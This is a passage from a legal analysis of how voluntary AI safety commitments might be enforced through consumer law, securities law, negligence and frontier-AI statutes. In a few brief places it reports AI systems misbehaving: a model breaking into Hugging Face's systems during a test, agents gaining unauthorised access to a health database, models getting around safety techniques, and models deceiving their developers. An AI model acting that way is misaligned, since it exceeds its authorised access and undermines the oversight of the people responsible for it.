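
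The Japanese parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. As its name suggests, it aims mainly to promote research and use. Three of its articles matter for enforcement:

- Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures under the Act.
- Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms, which is how the Hiroshima texts enter the law. The government adopted guidelines under this article in December 2025.
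- Article 16 requires the government to study AI's development and cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information.

The Act contains no fines and no power to order a company to withdraw a system. Companies have a legal duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for ignoring it. It also gives individuals no right to complain or sue. A person in Japan harmed by an AI system can ask officials to look into the case, but the officials may decide to do nothing.

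Official advice may have more influence in Japan than the text alone suggests, because large companies there have long been reluctant to defy a ministry in public. It may matter less to a foreign developer with few staff in the country. Officials would have to use other laws to issue an enforceable order. In June 2023, for example, the data protection commission used Japan's privacy law to warn OpenAI against collecting sensitive personal data without consent.

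### Reports in public purchasing

A government could give the Hiroshima reports legal force without passing a law by requiring companies that bid to supply it with AI to submit a current report and guarantee its accuracy in the contract. A false answer about testing would then be a breach of contract, and the government could end the contract or claim damages. In most legal systems, though, only the government could enforce the guarantee, because a citizen harmed by the AI would usually not be a party to the contract.

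Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large business customers consider counting a meaningful report in a supplier's favour, to strengthen the incentives to take part. They name no public buyer that already does this, and the OECD (2026) mentioned none when it announced the new version four months later. The recommendation is milder than a requirement, since a bidder without a report could still win.

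Buyers would have to ask for more than the reporting form requires. A report that mostly links to web pages gives them little to enforce, because the supplier can rewrite the pages after signing the contract. The contract would need to include the answers themselves and specify which describe current practice and which are only plans.

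## When breaking a voluntary promise is unlawful

Under consumer law in the United States, the EU and the UK, a company can break the law by misleading customers about whether it keeps a promise, even if it made the promise voluntarily. It rarely matters whether the company first made the promise at a summit or in an advertisement. A complainant usually struggles to show that the promise was definite and that it affected what customers chose.

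Suppose a developer signs the Seoul commitments and publishes a safety framework that promises to test every new frontier model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The framework also reserves the developer's right to revise it. On its chatbot's subscription page, the developer advertises models "tested under our safety framework". When a rival prepares a launch, the developer releases its own new model without running the biological test. The release causes no harm, but four months later a former employee tells a newspaper that the developer skipped the test.

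### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or act that is likely to mislead consumers who are behaving reasonably. The FTC's advertising guidance describes "material" as important to a decision to buy or use the product. A practice can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. The agency also does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, as a legal outline from ANA, the American advertisers' association, notes.

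The policy statement lists "failure to perform promised services" as an example of deception. The FTC has applied this principle most often to companies that broke their own privacy policies. For years, few American companies were legally required to publish a privacy policy, but if a company published one, the agency treated breaking it as deceptive.

In 2002 Microsoft settled an FTC case about the security it had claimed for its Passport sign-in service, although the FTC did not allege that anyone had broken in. The settlement supports bringing a case in the example, where the missing test has hurt nobody. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million for telling Safari users that it would not track them when it did. The FTC also accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with the advertising industry's voluntary code. The FTC could demand the money only because Google was already under an order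 from an earlier case.

The nearest precedent for enforcing an international commitment concerns data transfers from Europe. Under the Safe Harbor scheme and its successor, Privacy Shield, American companies could volunteer to follow principles that the US government had agreed with the European Commission. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part or did not follow the rules. Participating companies certified their compliance to the US Department of Commerce, and both sides had planned from the start for the FTC to enforce compliance. The governments behind the Seoul commitments made no such arrangement, so the FTC would have to base its case on what the developer told its customers.

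### The skipped test under American law

The promise to test "every" new model before release is firm, and much easier to use than a promise that the company "aims to" test. The developer might still argue that the new model was a small update of one it had already tested, so a complainant would need to check how the framework defines a new model. The Seoul text is less useful because it calls for risk assessment before release without naming a particular test.

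The product page makes it fairly easy to show that the promise reached consumers. If the promise appeared only in a 40-page document written for policy experts, the developer could argue that subscribers never saw it and that the document is a contribution to public debate, not advertising. The FTC (2016) acknowledged this kind of limit when it confined a policy on disguised advertisements to commercial speech that it has authority to regulate.

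That defence failed in 2002, when the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, even though Nike had made them in press releases and letters during a political controversy. The court reasoned that Nike was describing its own business to people who might buy its shoes. A developer's account of its own testing looks similar, particularly if its sales staff send the framework to customers.

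The least settled question is whether the promise mattered to customers. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material. But a biological weapons test mainly protects people other than the subscriber, and the developer could produce surveys showing that people choose chatbots on price and quality. The agency could answer that consumers also care about things that do not affect them directly. For example, it has long policed claims that a product was made in the United States. The developer's own marketing would also count against it, because companies rarely advertise what they think customers ignore.

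The right to revise the framework gives the developer only limited protection. It could have openly dropped the promise before releasing the model, but it left the promise on its website while doing the opposite. In 2004 the FTC also acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading course, which had rented out customers' details in breach of its privacy policy and then rewrote the policy to allow this. The FTC treated it as unfair to apply the new policy to information that customers had given under the old one. Someone who bought a year's subscription because of the testing promise could make a similar argument, though the developer did not take anything comparable to personal data from them by releasing the new model.

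The FTC would have a reasonable case if the product page repeated the promise, and a doubtful one if only the framework contained it. A first case would normally end in an order against further false claims, often lasting twenty years, rather than a fine. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. The agency has sometimes gone further, as in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models built from users' pictures after the company misled them about face recognition and deleting their photos.

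Subscribers cannot sue under section 5, and the FTC need not act on their complaints. The FTC's present leadership also seems wary of burdening AI companies. In December 2025 the agency cancelled an order that the previous leadership had imposed on Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews.

### State attorneys general

Every US state has a law against deceptive practices, and most let both consumers and the state attorney general sue. Attorneys general can usually seek penalties for a first offence, which makes them a greater legal risk to a company than the FTC.

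Washington, D.C.'s consumer statute is unusual in letting public interest organisations sue on behalf of consumers. In 2024 the city's highest court let an environmental group continue a case against Coca-Cola over the company's claims to be sustainable. Coca-Cola had argued that these were only aspirations, but the court held that even aspirational statements can mislead if they give a false picture of what a company is doing. A campaign group could try the same argument against an AI developer that advertises its commitment to safety but skips its own tests.

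The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, shows how a state might plead the skipped-test example. In the complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT was safe and had gone through adequate safety testing. Florida alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, cut months of testing to a week, and released the model after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

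Florida uses the framework as evidence that OpenAI knew what proper testing involved, but does not ask the court to enforce it. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state counts millions of ChatGPT users in Florida, so the two sides will probably argue about what counts as one violation. The attorney general asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), but the allegations remain unproven.

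Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and hiding known risks, including that it can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach, suing under state consumer law, won $942 million from Meta.

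Some of the states also want the court to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. The restriction would resemble the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot contain, except that a judge would enforce it. The order would be ambitious under a consumer statute, because courts usually remedy a false claim by ordering the company to stop making it.

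The attorneys general had already tried to extend consumer law in August, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop that kind of test until it could run one safely. Six of the fifteen states later joined the October suits. The letter is about an internal test, not anything OpenAI told consumers, so a deception claim would need a public statement that the incident showed to be false. The states might do better to call the test itself an unfair practice.

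None of these actions is known to rely on an international commitment. Florida's factual allegations quote advertisements, blog posts and former employees, but neither the Seoul commitments nor the Hiroshima code. The attorneys general cited neither text in their August letter, and press accounts of the October suits mention neither. This is partly because OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, eight days before it signed the Seoul text. An attorney general also has little reason to prove that consumers knew about the Seoul summit when the company told them directly that its product was safe.

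A future complaint could still use the commitments as background. Florida cites a federal children's privacy law to show what public policy requires, while stressing that all its claims rest on state law. The state could similarly cite the Seoul text as the companies' own description of responsible conduct. A voluntary pledge would carry less weight than a statute because no legislature adopted it.

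### The EU rule on codes of conduct

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a specific rule on voluntary codes. Under Article 6(2)(b), a trader that breaks a commitment in a code it has undertaken to follow misleads consumers if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified" and the trader has indicated "in a commercial practice that he is bound by the code". As with other misleading practices, the breach must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as subscribing, that they would not otherwise have taken.

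The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that no law imposes, so the developer cannot defend itself by saying that the Seoul commitments are voluntary. The commitments fit the definition fairly well. The developer's own framework may fit too, because a single trader can be responsible for a code under the directive, though a court might see the framework as an ordinary company policy.

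The promise to test every model passes the first condition. A regulator can verify it by asking for the test results, and the directive does not require that the public be able to verify it too. Many real statements would fail this condition. Anthropic, for example, says on its website that it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. "Working towards" expresses an aspiration, so a consumer would have to point to a firmer statement elsewhere.

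On the second condition, the words "tested under our safety framework" probably indicate to subscribers that the company follows the framework. They are much weaker evidence that it is bound by the Seoul text, which the product page does not mention. The company's reserved right to change the rules is a bigger problem here than in the United States. The developer can argue that nobody is bound by rules they may rewrite at will. A consumer body would reply that the company was bound until it published a revision, and it had not published one. Anthropic (2026) calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* "our voluntary framework" and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone relying on such a document must first establish which version applied at the relevant time.

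A complainant may not need the rule on codes. Article 6(1) also covers false information about a product's main characteristics, and its examples include the results and material features of "tests or checks carried out on the product". If the subscription page implies that the company ran a test it skipped, that information is false. This looks like the better claim in the example, and it avoids the argument about whether a framework is a code.

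National authorities and courts enforce the directive, and consumer organisations can often sue. When several countries jointly pursue a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. Consumers can also claim remedies such as compensation or the end of their contract. A business that buys access to the model is not a consumer and would have to rely on its contract or on other law. The directive also does not make a code legally binding. In *Bankia* (2018), a case about a Spanish banking code, the EU's Court of Justice held that countries need not give such codes legal force.

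European regulators have begun to apply these rules to chatbots. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after DeepSeek offered commitments, which the authority made binding.

The EU now treats environmental promises more strictly than promises about AI safety. Since 27 September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance must have a detailed public plan with verifiable targets, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. A similar rule for AI would make it unlawful for a developer to advertise a future safety measure without a plan for introducing it.

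### The British rule and the regulator's fines

Britain copied the EU rule on codes into its own regulations while it was a member state. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced those regulations in April 2025 but keeps an equivalent rule in section 226, on misleading actions. The skipped test would therefore raise almost the same questions in Britain as in France. The British regulator could also use the general ban on false information, without showing that the framework is a code.

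The main difference is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court order to stop a misleading practice. It can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law, fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to compensate consumers. For a large developer this is a far greater threat than a first FTC order, though the CMA chooses its cases and may prefer ones where people have clearly lost money.

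### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Investors can sue over a company's false statements without waiting for a regulator, and US law gives them two main claims. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor must show that the company made a materially false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor relied on it and lost money when the truth came out. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares sold under a registration statement can sue the company over a false statement in it without proving that the company knew it was false.

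Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it is exposed to both claims. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. An investor could hardly prove such a general phrase false. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, whose chief executive had broken the company's code of ethics. The court held that the code was inherently aspirational and did not promise that everyone would obey it.

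More specific safety claims have cost companies large sums. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in checking its dams. One collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued over this and other statements, many of them in sustainability reports, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. The case is a better model for AI than most consumer cases because the regulator sued over a company's voluntary claim to follow outside standards.

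If the developer in the example were listed and had told investors in its registration statement that it tested every model, the date of the skipped test would matter. If it skipped the test before selling the shares, the statement would be false, which could support a claim under section 11. If it skipped the test a year later, section 11 would not help, but investors could use Rule 10b-5 if the company kept repeating the promise. In either case, shareholders would have no loss to recover unless the newspaper story lowered the share price.

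Anthropic's prospectus makes it harder for investors to claim that the company presented its models as safe, because much of it warns about what might go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also warns that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

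Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If that reading is right, shareholders would have little basis to sue Anthropic for failing to pause alone.

However, courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's warning that any safety-related incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business". If Anthropic had been hiding a serious incident when it wrote this, the warning would not have protected it. Other complainants could also use the warning to support the view that safety matters to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic itself relied on that view in September 2026, when it answered public criticism from a departing researcher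 by pointing to its dangerous-capability tests and its scaling policy, as reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Anthropic's shareholders have one further option because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if the directors fail to strike that balance. The directors have a strong defence if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and did not act wholly unreasonably. People harmed by a model cannot bring this claim unless they also own enough shares.

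### Promises as evidence of reasonable care

If the untested model does help someone make a biological weapon and people fall ill, the victims could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their injuries. They could sue even if they had never seen an advertisement or bought anything.

The framework and the Seoul commitments would be evidence of what a careful developer does, but they would not be conclusive, because courts treat industry practice only as a guide. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios, but the court still found the owners at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available precautions. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Seoul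 text and still be negligent.

A company can break its own promise without being negligent. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court heard the case of a woman who had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the company's safety manual as the standard of ordinary care. The Supreme Court called this a mistake, because a company may set itself standards above what the law demands. The manual was still relevant evidence, but the jury had to decide for itself what was reasonable.

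A public promise can also help to establish the duty of care. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British mining group over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because Vedanta had published material taking responsibility for environmental standards across the group. In its negligence claim against OpenAI, Florida makes the related argument that the company voluntarily assumed its duties of care when it chose to sell ChatGPT there. A court might find a specific promise to run a test more persuasive than this broad claim about selling a product.

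Dutch judges have gone further with international codes. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45%. It relied partly on two voluntary texts, the UN principles on business and human rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, to decide what Dutch law's unwritten standard of care required. It held that it did not matter whether Shell had signed up to the UN principles. An appeal court cancelled the 45% target in 2024 but accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. A Dutch claimant could ask a judge to use the Hiroshima code in the same way, although the code is much newer and has less support.

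Causation would be the hardest part of the biological case. The victims would have to show that the skipped test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model, and that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model. Because the skipped test produced no result, the victims might have to persuade a court to let an expert test an archived copy of the model.

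### A Colombian court and UNESCO's guidance

An international text can also give content to a constitutional right. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a mother wanted a health insurer to waive the charges for her autistic son's care. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT legal questions and included its answers in his ruling, which favoured the child. The Constitutional Court had to decide whether this use of ChatGPT violated the right to a fair process.

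Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation in a judge's use of a chatbot, because he had reached his decision before consulting it. But the court set out principles for how judges may use AI, including transparency, human control and a duty to verify the output. It drew on UNESCO's guidance, including the non-binding 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The court then ordered the body that runs the country's judiciary to issue guidelines, and that body did so in December 2024.

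The court could do this because the Colombian constitution already guaranteed a fair process and gave the court power to protect it. UNESCO's guidance helped explain what that right means when a judge uses a chatbot. A claimant elsewhere could cite the Seoul or Hiroshima text in the same way, but only where national law already provides a right and a court to enforce it. The method works better against public bodies than against developers, since constitutions mainly bind the state.

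### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

If only definite promises create liability, a company's lawyers will advise it to make fewer of them. The skipped test was a problem because the developer had written "every new model". If it had written that it tests models "where appropriate", it could have skipped the test without losing customers. Anthropic raises a similar concern in its prospectus, warning in a passage that Lansing quotes that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors.

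Some evidence suggests that promises are becoming vaguer. xAI, for example, replaced a commitment to notify the police with a statement that it "may" do so. It is harder to show that fear of lawsuits caused this shift. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pause commitment, including competition. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued in 2025, months before the wave of state suits, that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude 4 Opus.

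The usual reply is that the public loses little when a company withdraws a promise it did not intend to keep, because the promise gave only false reassurance. Companies also want to look careful for commercial reasons, and a firm statement reassures people more than a vague one.

This reply is persuasive about insincere promises but less so about sincere ones. A developer that expects to run a test 95 times out of 100 might still avoid promising it because of the other five. Companies could also be penalised for candour, since outsiders often learn about small lapses only when the company admits them. The requirement that a statement be material reduces this risk, because a consumer regulator would probably not pursue a company that finished a round of tests three days late and said so.

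Legislators can prevent developers from staying silent by requiring them to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 does this and also bans certain false statements about following the framework. Without such a law, a developer can make a specific promise and still limit its legal exposure by committing either to run a test or to announce before release that it has not. A regulator could easily check that promise, and customers would learn about a missing test from the company rather than from a former employee.

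## Laws that turn published safety frameworks into duties

Under California's SB 53, a developer that skips a biological test it promised in its safety framework breaks the law, even if no customer has read the framework. The state has to show only that the developer made the promise and did not run the test. New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea have also passed laws that cover much of what companies promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Governments enforce all five laws, and an outsider who learns of a skipped test can usually do little more than report it to an official.

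### The skipped test under SB 53

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

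A test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons clearly belongs in such a framework. A company that does not follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though the law has no rule for counting violations.

The developer may have committed a second violation. It must publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. If that report claimed the test had taken place, the developer would have made a false statement about its compliance, which SB 53 also prohibits unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

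The developer might argue that it had already dropped the test from its framework and still had time to publish the change, since it has 30 days to do so. This argument looks weak because the developer must report on the new model no later than its release, and the report has to describe what the developer did to fulfil the framework.

A vaguer promise would have protected the developer much better. SB 53 sets no standard for what a framework must contain. It requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company that promises to test "where appropriate" is therefore nearly as safe from enforcement under this law as under consumer law.

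### Thresholds, dates and penalties

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a softer version in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the softer version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same reduced maximums for Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit duties take effect later.

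| Law | Who is covered | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Must a company follow its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
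| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, and an auditor checks |
| EU, AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Only through a voluntary code |
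| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | 22 January 2026 | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | The Act requires no published framework |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 treats as large. Such a company may worry more that the attorney general could prove in public that it broke its own rules.

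The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could prove more important than the state's penalties. It can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Large developers will also help pay for oversight (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). California instead left enforcement to its attorney general, who has many other laws to enforce.

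The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, protect them against intruders, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The Act does not mention safety frameworks. They appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, implement it and give it to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

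If a signatory broke its framework, the AI Office could use the breach as evidence that the company had failed to assess or reduce a risk, which the Act penalises. The breach would not be an offence by itself.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which no official can do under the three state laws. Enforcement would normally start with a request for information. The Commission does not have to announce such a request, so outsiders may not see the first uses of these powers. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

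South Korea's law is the weakest of the five, although the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce risks, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. If a company fails to do so, the ministry can order it to comply, and the company faces a fine only if it disobeys the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

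### What became of each Seoul commitment

The next table sets the eight commitments that the UK government published beside California's law and the European rules.

| Seoul commitment | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Publish a summary with each new model, and send the state regular summaries on internal use | Evaluate the model and assess its risks |
| II. Set thresholds | Describe the thresholds in the framework | Define which risks are acceptable (code) |
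| III. Explain safeguards | Describe them in the framework | Reduce the risks |
| IV. Stop if risks stay too high | Describe how risk assessments affect the decision to release | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable (code) |
| V. Keep improving | Review the framework every year | Keep methods up to date (code) |
| VI. Follow the commitments | "Implement" and "comply with" the framework | Put the framework into practice (code) |
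| VII. Be open with the public | Publish the framework, and explain any redactions | Give the framework to the AI Office, and publish a summary if necessary (code) |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Report how far outsiders took part in each assessment | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions (code) |

In Seoul, companies also agreed that when their approaches changed they would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". California's version of this clause, in SB 53, adds a deadline and a penalty, which the Seoul text lacks. It requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days".

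When xAI weakened its framework in August 2025 without a clear justification, it risked only criticism. A similar change today could lead to a penalty under SB 53, which requires companies to justify such changes. But the justification does not have to be a good one, and a company could probably comply by explaining that its rivals had dropped the same safeguard.

The strongest Seoul promise, not to develop or release a model whose risks a company cannot contain, has no real equivalent in the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an early version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban. CSIS cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the general public. The decision matched the Seoul text, but no authority could have compelled it. Since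 August, the European Commission has at least been able to order a company to withdraw such a model from the EU market.

If a company puts a promise to stop in its framework, SB 53 can still make that promise binding until the company removes it and gives a reason. The law also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a company wrote there that it follows the Seoul commitments, the attorney general would have an argument for holding it to them.

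Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a separate document for their legal duties, can limit this risk by keeping bolder promises in their voluntary policies. The attorney general could reply that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide which document the company must follow.

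### Who is left out

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, no matter where the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The computing threshold excludes far more companies than location does. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were above the European threshold but below the American one.

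That count is probably too low. SB 53 also counts the computing power used to refine a model after its first training run, and companies seldom disclose that figure. Anthropic has no model on the list but publishes a compliance document. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Business groups that opposed SB 53 argued that its coverage should depend on how dangerous a model is, not on the size of its developer. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. They had a good point, though some of them also wanted lower penalties and fewer duties for the companies the law covers. The European Commission can deal with such a case by designating a smaller model, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting in January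 2027.

SB 53 has another gap for smaller developers. A company that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents. But the section on penalties covers only large developers, so the attorney general could not use it against a smaller one that did neither.

These laws also leave out most people harmed by AI. If an applicant loses her housing benefit because of a fraud score, the harm falls far short of what these laws define as a catastrophe. The EU code goes further than the American laws by including risks to fundamental rights, but it also covers only the most powerful models, not a town's scoring software.

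SB 53 may not require developers to report even a serious incident. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. An incident qualifies only if it involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody is known to have been hurt when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Unless the model deceived OpenAI in this way, the company may have had no duty to report the incident to the state.

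A month later OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by making it harder for competitors to catch up.

### What employees, auditors and campaign groups can do

None of the three state laws lets the public sue a developer for breaking its framework. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the penalties. New York divides enforcement between its attorney general and the new office, as Davis Polk explains. The EU and South Korea also rely on officials for enforcement, though the AI Act gives people in the EU some ways to complain.

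SB 53 lets employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a breach of the law. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to deal with the problem. The employee can seek an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

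This protection does not cover disclosures to newspapers, so the former employee who told one about the skipped test took a greater risk than necessary. It also does not cover contractors, who often do outside testing, because the legislature removed them from the bill shortly before passing it.

SB 53 also helps employees in other jobs. The expert group that advised California's governor had noticed that a company might break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. California's general whistleblower statute mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, so it might not have protected an engineer who reported such a release. If the policy is part of the company's framework, SB 53 now makes the release illegal, so the engineer can rely on the general statute.

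New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act. Illinois kept such protections, along with confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the EU, a separate directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Auditors may be more useful than whistleblowers because they do not depend on someone being brave enough to speak. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises rules on the auditor's access to the company and on publishing the results. An auditor who compares the framework with the test records should notice a missing test.

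California's bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. CSIS warns that laws like Illinois's could discourage small research groups from auditing, since auditors can face penalties.

Campaign groups have fewer options. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only those reports that come from developers. Groups cannot use the state's public records law to obtain the developers' reports. From 2027, they will see annual summaries that do not name the companies.

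California's Unfair Competition Law may give private plaintiffs a way to sue. It lets them seek an injunction against a business practice that breaks another statute, sometimes even when that statute gives them no right to sue. They must have lost money or property, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this condition if it diverted staff time to counter the practice.

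SB 53 reserves only actions for the civil penalty to the attorney general, and another clause preserves people's rights and remedies under existing law. A developer would object that the legislature reserved all enforcement for the attorney general. I think a group has a reasonable argument that it can sue, but I don't consider the question settled.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face intrusion and alleges many other cases of AI agents acting without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian health database. The groups want the court to freeze the companies' models, according to the headline of Associated Press' *Advocacy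 groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). A freeze would go far beyond anything the attorney general can obtain under SB 53.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

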